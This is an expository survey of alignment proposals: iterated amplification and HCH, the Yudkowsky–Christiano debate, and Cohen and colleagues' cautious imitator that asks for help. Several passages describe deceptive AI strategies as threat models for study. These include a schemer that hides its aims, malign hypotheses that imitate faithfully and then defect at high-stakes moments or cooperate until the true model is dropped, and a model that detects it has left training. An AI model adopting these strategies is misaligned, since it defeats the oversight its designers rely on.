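This changes what the loop approaches in the limit. HCH contains only people, whereas the approval-based tree alternates between people and models, with each model trained to win the approval of a person who relies on an older model. Such models may produce ideas that no person would have had but that people can recognize as good, so this tree could be more capable than HCH. They may also produce bad ideas that sound convincing, and if the flaws take years to show, the method will look better than it is until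 then. Hubinger mentions one way to get HCH back, which is to have the person answer before seeing the model's answer and base the approval score only on how close the two answers are.

A commenter on Cotra's summary asked for separate names for the two designs, arguing that imitating a group of people is safe but optimizing a reward from the group isn't. The distinction also limits the conclusions that the 2018 experiments can support. Christiano and colleagues trained their model by imitation, but they suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the amplified human and train the model to maximize it, in which case the argument that imitation is safe wouldn't apply.

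Even the imitative version gives the model some influence over what it has to imitate, because the human's answers depend on the model's. Hubinger points out that a model that took this into account might simplify its answers to make the human who reads them easier to predict. The model would then imitate the human more accurately but help less. To prevent this, Hubinger wants the model to be myopic, meaning it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the answer's effects. The amplified human would also inspect the model for deception, at intervals or throughout training.

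Whether inspection works depends on how well the inspectors' tools resist exploitation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, rates how easily a system in training could exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that help train it. It rates the ease as "medium" for plain imitation and "high" for imitative amplification. It rates the incentive to do so as low for plain imitation.

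### Tests with algorithms and with people

In the 2018 experiments, a short program took the place of the human. It could split each kind of question but couldn't solve the larger ones efficiently. The table lists the five tasks and how often the researchers consulted this program in training.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a shuffle of 64 items many times and track one item | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
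| Find a variable's value from a list of 64 definitions | Find the values it depends on, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point | Find a point closer to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

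To limit these consultations, the researchers trained a second model to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers. They used this model with copies of the main model to produce training examples for the main model. These steps all ran at the same time instead of in separate rounds. The researchers raised the problem size from 8 to 64, increasing it each time the main model matched at least 85% of its training answers.

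The main model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a comparison model trained on the correct answers. The comparison model needed tens of millions of those answers, while amplification needed only thousands of answers from the program that stood in for the human. Those would have been the main expense if a real person had given them. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

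These results show that the loop can be stable without anyone supplying correct answers, but the researchers chose tasks with a known method of splitting, so it remains open whether people can split the questions that matter. Christiano and colleagues argue that useful splits should exist because they only have to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from the group. Someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system, for example, could ask helpers about the cost, the risks and who would benefit, then weigh up the answers.

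The trained model also answers directly instead of keeping the tree, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to use methods quite different from the ones that produced its training examples. This helps efficiency, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often wasteful. But it weakens the argument that the system is safe because it consists of people. That argument applies to the model's answers only as far as they match the tree's, and it doesn't apply to how the model arrives at them.

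Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied the part that the algorithms left out. In its experiments on factored cognition, people stood in for the copies of the model. Each participant saw a small piece of a larger problem and worked on it for a short time, so the group could succeed only if the pieces fitted together. Because the experiments used people, a failure couldn't come from a poorly trained model. But such experiments can establish much less than the plan needs. According to Cotra's summary, the plan requires that some people be able to raise their abilities without limit by delegating to helpers. Success on small problems is consistent with this assumption, but also with the method failing on harder problems.

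Another obstacle is that each real example takes a person's time. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, Hubinger suggests training an adversary to choose the questions where human data would help most. In the 2020 overview, he adds that the model could stand in for the human on a fixed share of the questions, or whenever it is confident.

### What current training has in common with the loop

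Developers now often let a model reason at length and then train a model on the results. The long reasoning serves as amplification, and the training is distillation. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that imitating a stronger model's outputs can reproduce most or all of its performance with little compute. When the stronger model got its abilities from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from a score, copying them takes far less compute than the original training did.

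In Christiano's loop, a person's judgment about how to split a question makes each teacher better than the last. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming differs because much of its improvement comes from checking whether an answer is right or a program runs, which makes it more like AlphaGo Zero. A student that imitates a teacher trained this way is imitating the result of maximizing a reward. *RLSR* (2025) cites Christiano and colleagues' paper alongside later work on splitting problems recursively, but it trains models on a reward they give themselves, so it is closer to the approval-based version.

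Greenblatt considers whether distillation could remove bad aims from a capable model. One could train a weaker model, which doesn't yet have those aims, on the capable model's outputs and hope that only the abilities carry over. The weaker model might instead learn to predict a schemer, meaning an AI that hides its aims while pursuing them. Greenblatt suggests that even this might be an improvement, because the predicted schemer wouldn't directly control the weaker model's internal workings. Researchers could test this. It is a much more modest hope than that of Christiano, who wanted each copy to inherit good behavior from a teacher known to have it.

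### Does safety survive composition?

In 2018, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the plan would fail, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person, and said this avoids the usual dangers of training an AI to win approval. His doubts were about groups of copies and inexact copies.

A group can do things that none of its members understand. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. If many good people each carry out a few steps of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on what the computation does.

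He gave the example of people who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses fairly advanced calculus. If they did it by operating a machine they didn't understand, the machine's aims would matter rather than theirs.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that safe parts make a safe whole. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever will persuade someone. His plan is to build weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them in ways that don't introduce such optimization, and repeat. He agreed that good people could still collectively carry out a harmful search, which would defeat the plan. The disagreement was then about whether people can split difficult thinking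 into parts they understand, and Christiano proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with Go. He argued that if a network plays slightly better the longer it runs, but only up to a point, training further networks to predict its later states won't get past that point, because the training includes no outside information about which moves win. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He expected that people with enough total time would reach good enough answers, even if each person worked only briefly.

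### How exact does a copy have to be?

Yudkowsky's second doubt starts from the difference between getting a program with a desired property and getting one with only that property. We can check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes by running it, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. Exact imitation avoids this problem because the copy's output has no property that the person's output lacks. Whether an inexact copy avoids it depends on how the copy is inexact. Little is lost if the copy is the same person but slightly less clever, but if we know only that a judge can't tell the copy from a person, it could contain anything the judge can't detect.

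The loop makes this harder because, from the second round on, each model imperfectly imitates a group that includes imperfect imitations. Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that good intentions would survive repeated imitation.

Like Christiano, he thought copying someone exactly is often harder than outperforming them. He concluded that an AI able to copy people well enough for the plan might already be dangerously capable, so the plan would need a safe superintelligence before it could start.

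One way to use learners that nobody trusts is to train many different predictors and compare them with real people wherever they disagree. Yudkowsky worked out what this could cost. Suppose a dishonest predictor reserves a millionth of its probability for harmful messages and otherwise predicts perfectly. Each comparison with a real person then lowers its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by about one part in a million. After N comparisons, the odds have fallen by a factor of

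e^(N/1,000,000)

so it takes about seven million comparisons to reach 1,000 to 1. In the plan as Yudkowsky understood it, each comparison uses a day of someone's work. The cost comes from the leniency of log loss toward things that people never do.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of comparisons would be enough to remove each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about training large collections of predictors efficiently. Running a million of them would cause a millionfold slowdown, which he agreed was unacceptable, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would probably be too much.

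His larger concession was that perfect imitation isn't plausible, so his plan couldn't rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer who could see the weaker system's reasoning and detect harmful side effects, and he wanted methods for finding the situations in which a system would behave worst. A copy could then be less capable than the person and make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that much of the safety comes from oversight, and the promise that the AI does only what a person would do is no longer enough to show that the plan is safe.

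Language models have since weakened one part of Yudkowsky's case. Early base models produced passable imitations of human writing while being far less capable than people, so useful imitation didn't require superintelligence. But Yudkowsky was asking for copies that remain sensible and decent when thousands of them work together in an unfamiliar arrangement, and passable writing is weak evidence of that.

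### Is HCH itself safe?

Hubinger hopes that if training worked perfectly and the model matched HCH, all the optimization in the tree would come from people, whom the designers can select and instruct, rather than from memetic selection, where ideas spread because they are good at spreading. A persuasive mistake could pass up the tree through many people without anyone being able to check it, because each person sees only one fragment of the problem. People in the tree might also follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

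Wei Dai, another critic of the plan, doubted that even well-intentioned people would reason well under these conditions. In some fields, experiments and proofs expose mistakes. Where such checks are missing, as in politics and religion, people's views tend to drift apart, and many of the questions about human values that an advanced AI would have to decide may lack these checks too. But Christiano thought the people involved needed only to make some progress toward becoming wiser while keeping their values, and could leave the hard philosophical questions for later.

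HCH might also be safe but not very capable. Hubinger notes that if some problems need a flash of insight that people can't reproduce by answering smaller questions, a tree of people won't solve them. In 2020, he expected imitation of human language to do well at general decision-making and badly at fine motor control, which was a good guess about where training on text would be strong.

### Wyeth's smarter advisor

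In 2025, Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed a new version called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. Wyeth considered the earlier schemes unstable because the amplification step could go wrong. In the new version, a person, called the principal, gains extra ability from a separately trained advisor that is slightly smarter. The principal consults the advisor under strict rules meant to ensure that, on average, no advice leaves the principal worse off. An imitator then learns to copy the principal and advisor together, and becomes the principal for a smarter advisor.

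The rules have to account for an advisor that chooses what to reveal. In a simplified form of Wyeth's example, the principal can take $6 or gamble on ten locked boxes. Each box is as likely to be full as empty, and the principal wins $10 if a box drawn at random is full. Without advice, the gamble is worth $5. If the advisor opens seven boxes and all are full, the gamble is worth at least $7, so the principal should gamble.

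If the advisor opens only five and all are full, the principal should be more careful. The other five would normally be full half the time, making the gamble worth $7.50. But the advisor may have looked inside all ten and kept quiet about the empty ones, and then the gamble is worth only $5. If the principal can show that the advisor can't open the other five locks, then the advisor can't have left those boxes out because they were empty, and $7.50 is the right estimate. Knowing what an advisor can't compute can therefore make its advice safer to use.

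Most of the mathematics for such rules was still missing, and Wyeth put the chance of catastrophe at about 25% even if everyone did everything right. Wyeth later doubted that the proposal was workable in its original form. The rules depend on a limit to what the advisor can compute, which is hard to establish for a language model because it may have absorbed the results of a huge amount of computation during training. Wyeth still thought the scheme could help theoretical research.

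### Copying what a person knows, or how a person learns

Steven Byrnes objects to the imitation step. He accepts that imitation can capture a person as they are today, but not how they come to understand a new subject over months. Replacing the principal with a copy would therefore lose the ability that makes human researchers useful. A separate system could let the copy keep learning, but that system would have its own objective. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps training to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

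His 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* develops the argument with another game-playing program. This program starts with random weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and adjusts them as it improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained to predict each move throughout this process. The transformer's weights are then frozen. To keep imitating the program as it learns, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of further changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes agrees that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could find and run the program's learning procedure. He thinks a transformer can't in practice.

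Wyeth replied that a good imitator should also copy how a person learns. A better imitator could update its weights while it runs, using a method it learned through imitation training. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle if the designers already had a family of learning procedures that included the human one. He then asked why anyone would still need the advisor, since a million fast copies of a good researcher could work on the problem directly. Wyeth answered that a copy might not remain accurate over a thousand years of simulated work, and that many short runs in parallel would be less capable than other kinds of AI.

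Other commenters defended language models as they are, arguing that a model can write notes while it works and read them later, so its reasoning isn't limited to the calculation behind a single token. Byrnes replies that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He imagines a model that saw no linear algebra in training and is then given several textbooks on it in its prompt. A person would change over weeks of studying the books, but the model would meet the same unfamiliar text at every token with the same weights. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to go beyond what the books contain. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Byrnes says that nobody has run the textbook experiment, though it would be a direct test. Discoveries by today's leading models can't replace it, because those models learn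 by reinforcement as well as by imitation.

This objection applies less to Christiano's original loop than to Wyeth's. Christiano's loop never needed a copy that learns for months, and each round of distillation changes the weights, so the next model begins with what the previous group had to work out. But the group has to reach a new idea before a model can learn it. If its members each work for only a day and pass on only written answers, they face the same difficulty as the people in Yudkowsky's example, who know only arithmetic and have to invent Hessian-free optimization.

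## An imitator that asks for help when unsure

Inexact imitators are hard to trust because nobody knows in advance where they will go wrong. An imitator can often detect some of these cases itself, when several explanations of the demonstrator's past behavior fit equally well but lead to different actions. In work released in 2021 and published in 2022, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that hands the decision back to the demonstrator in such cases.

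Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the learner could start over, as a driving program can if it gets a new car after every crash. An imitator of the sales representative can't, because a client who has left in anger can't be reset, and no simulation would cover everything that real clients want. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow no resets, even for training, and no separate training period. The imitator acts from the first step, and at any step it can query the demonstrator, who then chooses that action instead.

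### Acting on the lowest estimate

The imitator starts with a list of models, which are policies the demonstrator might be following. Each model has a prior weight, which is the probability the imitator initially assigns to it, and the weights add up to 1. The list can be infinite. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy within a certain time limit, with more weight on shorter programs.

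After a query, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the demonstrator's choice. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights, because those actions aren't evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

The imitator next ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a top set. If w₁ is the largest weight, w₂ the next largest and so on, model n stays in the top set when

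wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. If four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and α is 0.1, the first three stay and the fourth drops out because its weight is less than a tenth of the total. A smaller α keeps more models, up to a maximum of 1/α.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose the top set has two models. One gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator does A with probability 0.6, does B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

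If the first model is true, B happens with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the demonstrator had acted alone. If the second model is true, A happens with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 instead of 0.6. In both cases, the action becomes 1.3 times as likely, which is 1 plus the probability of asking. No action's probability can grow by more than this factor as long as the true model is in the top set.

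An imitator that averaged the two models equally would do B a quarter of the time, whichever model was true. An imitator that uses the minimum is much more cautious, because it never does B on its own initiative if even one model in the top set gives B a probability of zero.

### Five theorems and two assumptions

All five theorems assume realizability, which here means that the true demonstrator is on the list with a positive prior weight. The list only has to describe the demonstrator, since the imitator doesn't need to predict the rest of the world. Still, Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption will fail in many real settings. They hope a close approximation would be enough but don't prove it.

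The last two theorems also assume fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. This assumption fails if a client replies differently after learning that a machine sent the email, or if the demonstrator notices that the queries only come in emergencies and becomes more careful.

Write w for the true demonstrator's prior weight, |A| for the number of possible actions, and θₜ for the probability of asking at step t. One theorem concerns whether the truth stays in the top set:

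P(the true model is always in the top set) ≥ 1 − α/w

The true model can leave the top set only if its posterior weight falls below α, which means the inverse of that weight exceeds 1/α. The inverse starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises. By a standard inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

The limited-querying theorem bounds how much the imitator asks over its whole life:

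E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

E is the average over all the ways events could go. The cube appears because the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it asks. The underlying result bounds the squared disagreement among the top models at the steps where evidence arrives, and evidence arrives with probability θₜ, which adds a third factor. Since the sum is finite, the imitator can ask with a probability above 10% at only finitely many steps. The total number of queries can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

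A third theorem shows that the imitator's action probabilities approach the demonstrator's if the truth stays in the top set. The cubed gaps between the two sum to at most s/(1 − α/w). A fourth theorem shows that the total KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over the first t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step goes to zero.

The fifth theorem, called preserving unlikeliness, is the main safety result. Take any bad event that might happen within t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acted the whole time. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the truth stays in the top set is at most

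t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³

This bound goes to zero as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. Making the event a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to the first logarithm.

Earlier theory assumed a limit on how bad an outcome could be. Cohen and colleagues assume no limit, reasoning that people may keep an event very unlikely precisely because it would be so terrible. They think a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

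At each step of a history, the proof allows the history's probability to grow by a factor of up to 1 + θₜ. This is pessimistic, because an imitator that is certain to ask (θₜ = 1) leaves every probability unchanged, yet the proof still allows it to double.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the learner on a small simulated problem. The demonstrator works at an expensive travel agency and picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a yes to each question with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The demonstrator knows these probabilities by intuition but couldn't write them down.

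Each of the twelve probabilities has three possible values, so the list contains 3¹² = 531,441 models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations so far more than a hundred times as likely as the right set does. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one recommended restaurant without a star.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps (1.5% of steps), averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. On average, only three steps in eight bring a request. The imitator never needs to ask at the others, because every model predicts that the demonstrator will do nothing. It therefore queried on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests.

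One decision from step 1,000 shows how cautious the rule is. The best-supported model assigned a probability of 2/9 to a certain combination of answers for the second client, while another model assigned it 1/9. The other model had only about one four-millionth of the best-supported model's weight, but that was enough to keep it in the top set, so the imitator used 1/9.

The theorems guarantee much less for the same problem. Suppose all the models start with equal weight, so w is 1/531,441. The demonstrator has 17 possible actions, made up of 16 combinations of answers plus doing nothing. The top row of the table uses the α from the experiment, and the middle row uses the largest α that keeps the chance of losing the true model at 1% or less.

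| Prior weight of the truth | α | Chance of losing the truth, at most | Sum of cubed query probabilities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/531,441 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 1/531,441 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Nearly 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 6 × 10⁸ |

The limit on losing the truth is excellent. The limit on querying is useless at this scale, because even an imitator that asked at every one of the 32,768 steps would have a sum of 32,768, far below the limit of 2 × 10⁵⁰. In the actual runs, the sum averaged at most about 487, since a cubed probability is never larger than the probability.

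The safety bound contains the same enormous constant. In this problem, it falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability of the bad event is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹). Even the least likely possible history of 32,768 steps has a probability above e^(−240,000). The bound therefore gives no protection against any event that the demonstrator could cause.

The protection is stronger against events that the demonstrator would never cause, and it follows directly from the rule. If the true model gives an action zero probability, the minimum is also zero as long as that model stays in the top set. The imitator can therefore send the Michelin-star client to an ordinary restaurant only if the true model has dropped out of the top set, which has a chance of at most 5 in a billion.

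The limited-querying theorem establishes that querying eventually becomes rare, for any demonstrator on any such list and in any environment. But a designer can't use it to work out whether this will take an hour or longer than the age of the universe. The evidence that it can happen quickly comes from the experiment, where conditions were favorable. Each wrong model was wrong in the same way every time a particular client called, so a few hundred queries exposed nearly all of them. No model on the list predicted perfectly for 30,000 steps and then made one disastrous error.

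Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a run of queries and using the resulting weights as the new prior. If each answer rules out models holding half the remaining weight, the true model's weight nearly doubles each time, and about 19 doublings would take it from 1/531,441 to almost 1. The bottom row of the table shows the resulting bound, which is far smaller but still thousands of times too large for a run of this length. They also describe a case where this barely helps. One wrong model errs only at step 1, another only at step 2, and so on, so each answer removes just one model.

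### A solution to inner alignment?

That case became the center of an online dispute. Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, wrote *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), which presented the learner as a way to limit what an inner optimizer could achieve. An inner optimizer is a goal-seeking process that arises inside a trained model and may pursue something other than what the training rewarded. Inner alignment is the problem of keeping such a process from doing harm.

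In Cohen's setting, the inner optimizer would be one of the models on the list. It might work out what the demonstrator would do and predict that for years, keeping its weight high, then make a false prediction when doing so would have a large effect. Nobody could identify such a malign hypothesis beforehand from its record. But if the true model is still in the top set, it gives the false action a low probability, so the imitator probably asks the demonstrator, whose answer discredits the malign hypothesis.

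Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating corresponds to the training process, which selects among models, any of which could be an inner optimizer. Hubinger withdrew the objection, but he still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training isn't Bayesian.

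The defense also depends on α being low enough. Koen Holtman, another commenter, imagined ten billion equally weighted models that agree until a certain step, when all but the true one predict an action that kills the demonstrator. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it isn't, the imitator kills the demonstrator. When the imitator later asks for help, the dead demonstrator takes no action, and the imitator gradually learns to do nothing. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every model stays in the top set and the imitator asks for help before acting.

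Holtman's example doesn't contradict the theorems, because α/w is 10⁶ there, which makes the guarantee about the top set vacuous. But it shows how much depends on estimating w, and Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on that. If the designers set α too high, the top set may exclude the true model, and if they set it too low, the bound on querying becomes large, since it grows with the cube of 1/α.

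### How many questions?

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked how the number of queries depends on the true model's prior weight. His test case has N equally likely hypotheses, only one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. With four hypotheses, the predictions might look like this:

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
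|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | A | A | A | A |
| Bad hypothesis 1 | B | A | B | A |
| Bad hypothesis 2 | A | B | B | A |
| Bad hypothesis 3 | A | A | B | B |

At every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with the other three. The majority is right three times and catastrophically wrong at decision 3, but the learner can't tell beforehand which decision that is. To be safe, it must ask at decision 1, which removes one bad hypothesis, at decision 2, which removes another, and at decision 3. With N hypotheses, it may need N − 1 queries, or roughly one divided by the truth's prior weight. Christiano thought a real person's prior weight was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the number of queries absurdly large.

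Cohen agreed that no method could avoid this in the worst case and that his own bound was even worse. But he found the worst case far-fetched for the early stages. If the demonstrator's first action is to write a particular paragraph, at least half of the hypotheses that began with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. As long as queries keep eliminating such a large share, the number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen expected that if this phase ended at all, the remaining hypotheses would mainly be ones that can predict the demonstrator well but make errors on purpose. The number of further queries would then depend on the ratio of malign weight to true weight.

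Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, sketched an algorithm with this kind of drawback. It assumes two possible actions and hypotheses that predict with certainty. The designers must know that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign hypotheses together have at most ε. They discard every hypothesis that weighs less than δ. At each step, the algorithm adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. It takes the action with the larger total if the totals differ by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise, it asks for help.

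A lead larger than ε is safe to act on because the same side would still be ahead without the malign hypotheses. If the lead is smaller than ε and plenty of weight remains, the two sides are almost equal, so the answer to a query eliminates about half the weight. This can happen roughly log(1/ε) times before the remaining weight is close to ε. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis weighing δ or more, which allows about ε/δ further queries. With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, the total is around 1,000 queries, compared with a million in Christiano's worst case.

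Kosoy's sketch also assumes that any predictor built only from harmless hypotheses is safe. Kosoy thought this plausible but wanted a proof, having pointed out earlier that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, under one hypothesis the demonstrator might open a valve by hand and close it later, while under another a machine opens and closes it automatically. An imitator that opens the valve by hand, following the first hypothesis, and then leaves the closing to the machine, following the second, would leave the valve open.

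Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the number of queries for a demonstrator who never acts at random. For one who does, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error. That would raise the number from 1,000 to about a million.

He worried more about the size of the ratio, which he thought might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If describing a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising if the true model needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit, that difference gives a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. A learner that needed 2¹⁰⁰ queries and made a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years.

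Cohen's best guess was that the true model would be shorter than a malign one, which has to predict the demonstrator and also decide when to stop doing so. Whether malign hypotheses would get much weight at all is a separate dispute. He also argued that the ratio of weights could overstate the number of queries needed. A single malign hypothesis with a thousand times the true model's weight takes only one query to expose. Many queries are needed only if many such hypotheses err at different times.

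Cohen thought that hypotheses with goals of their own would tend to err at the same few moments, when a false prediction would have the greatest effect. If they spread their errors out, they would use up the queries the demonstrator was willing to answer, which would help the ones that waited. But the ones that erred early would gain nothing, so he saw no reason for any of them to go first. Christiano replied that if there are a billion competent malign hypotheses and the demonstrator will answer only a billion queries, some hypothesis should be able to do at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

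Cohen replied that the imitator asks for help whenever the models disagree, so it doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous. Hubinger then suggested that the malign hypotheses might cooperate by imitating the demonstrator perfectly until the truth had dropped out of consideration. Cohen answered that the truth never drops out if α is low enough, and the theorem about the top set supports him. By this point, they disagreed mostly about the number of queries. A low α protects against the malign hypotheses no matter when they make their errors, but nobody had shown that people could answer all the queries it would require.

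Amplification would be more demanding still. Christiano observed that in an HCH tree of N people or copies, the allowed increase in the risk of catastrophe at each node might have to be as small as 1/N. Cohen thought the method could probably meet that limit but hadn't proved it, and his bound on the KL divergence doesn't approach zero as the imitator gets more data. When a commenter asked about repeated rounds of distillation, Cohen said the bounds for the separate rounds should combine but would grow.

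### Whether any of this carries over to neural networks

Cohen claimed to have solved inner alignment only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning. The learner has to keep many models and weight each one correctly. Training a neural network normally produces one model, which Hubinger compared to the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. He saw no easy way to get the next thousand. If training found a malign network more easily than an honest one, there would be no honest model whose predictions could differ from the malign network's.

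Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. Robotics researchers had already built a similar system, EnsembleDAgger (2019), which Cohen and colleagues cite. It trains a group of imitators and defers to the demonstrator when they disagree enough, which made imitation more robust. Such tests took place in environments that restart, and none of the imitators was trying to evade the check.

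Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, warned that the top models might all make the same mistake, and Cohen agreed that this could happen with neural networks. Hubinger thought it likely, citing evidence that networks trained in the same way behave similarly and become more alike as they get larger. If five networks learn the same error from the same data, they will agree on it, and the imitator won't ask for help. Realizability prevents this in Cohen's learner by guaranteeing that at least one model is right.

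The minimum rule would also ask for help too often in long texts. Suppose several language models choose each token by this rule and differ just enough to leave a 5% chance of a query at each token. The chance of finishing a 200-token reply without a query is then 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. Most of these queries would be about harmless choices of wording. The rule can't distinguish these from dangerous disagreements because it depends on how likely actions are, not on their consequences.

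Kosoy also proposed training a network to be cautious in a huge variety of artificial worlds, where its mistakes during training would do no harm. The network would score zero for asking. If it made a prediction instead, its score would depend on the largest ratio between a probability it gave and the true one. In a simplified version, the score might be 1 minus 0.9 times that ratio, so an exact prediction would earn 0.1, and one that doubled the true probability of some outcome would earn −0.8. Like the minimum rule, this punishes overestimates.

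Hubinger replied that a network trained on a score isn't guaranteed to pursue it. He also expected that any competitive system could tell from internet text that it had left training. Kosoy answered that the system couldn't tell if the real world came from the same distribution as the artificial worlds. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty then lay in this assumption, but he seriously doubted that it could hold in practice. The assumption is realizability again, applied to the whole world instead of just the demonstrator, so Kosoy's proposal needs a stronger assumption than Cohen's learner does.

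### Later learners that ask or stop

Later work has looked for ways to decide when to ask without weighing every hypothesis. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor and tries to avoid any irreparable error. Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that this is impossible in general. If the agent's queries become rare, then in some problems it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

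In the proof, each situation is a point on a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 30,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. It has to guess in nearly all the sections, so it is wrong almost half the time. If the risk changes with position as fast as the proof allows, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 120,000 chance of catastrophe. The agent then has about a 2% chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe.

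The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when there is no threat of catastrophe. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks for help. As the task gets longer, the share of steps on which the agent asks and the total added risk of catastrophe both go to zero.

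This check gives some protection against the malign hypotheses in the 2021 dispute. However much weight such a hypothesis has, the agent won't act on it unless the mentor has taken the same action in similar circumstances. The protection depends on how similarity is measured. Two emails that differ only by the word "not" can be close by most measures, even though they have opposite meanings.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to an agent that also has to do its job well. Without help, this is impossible in some environments. If one of two untried buttons leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, an agent can't test them safely. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its queries become rare. Unlike Cohen's demonstrator, the mentor always does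 the same thing in the same situation.

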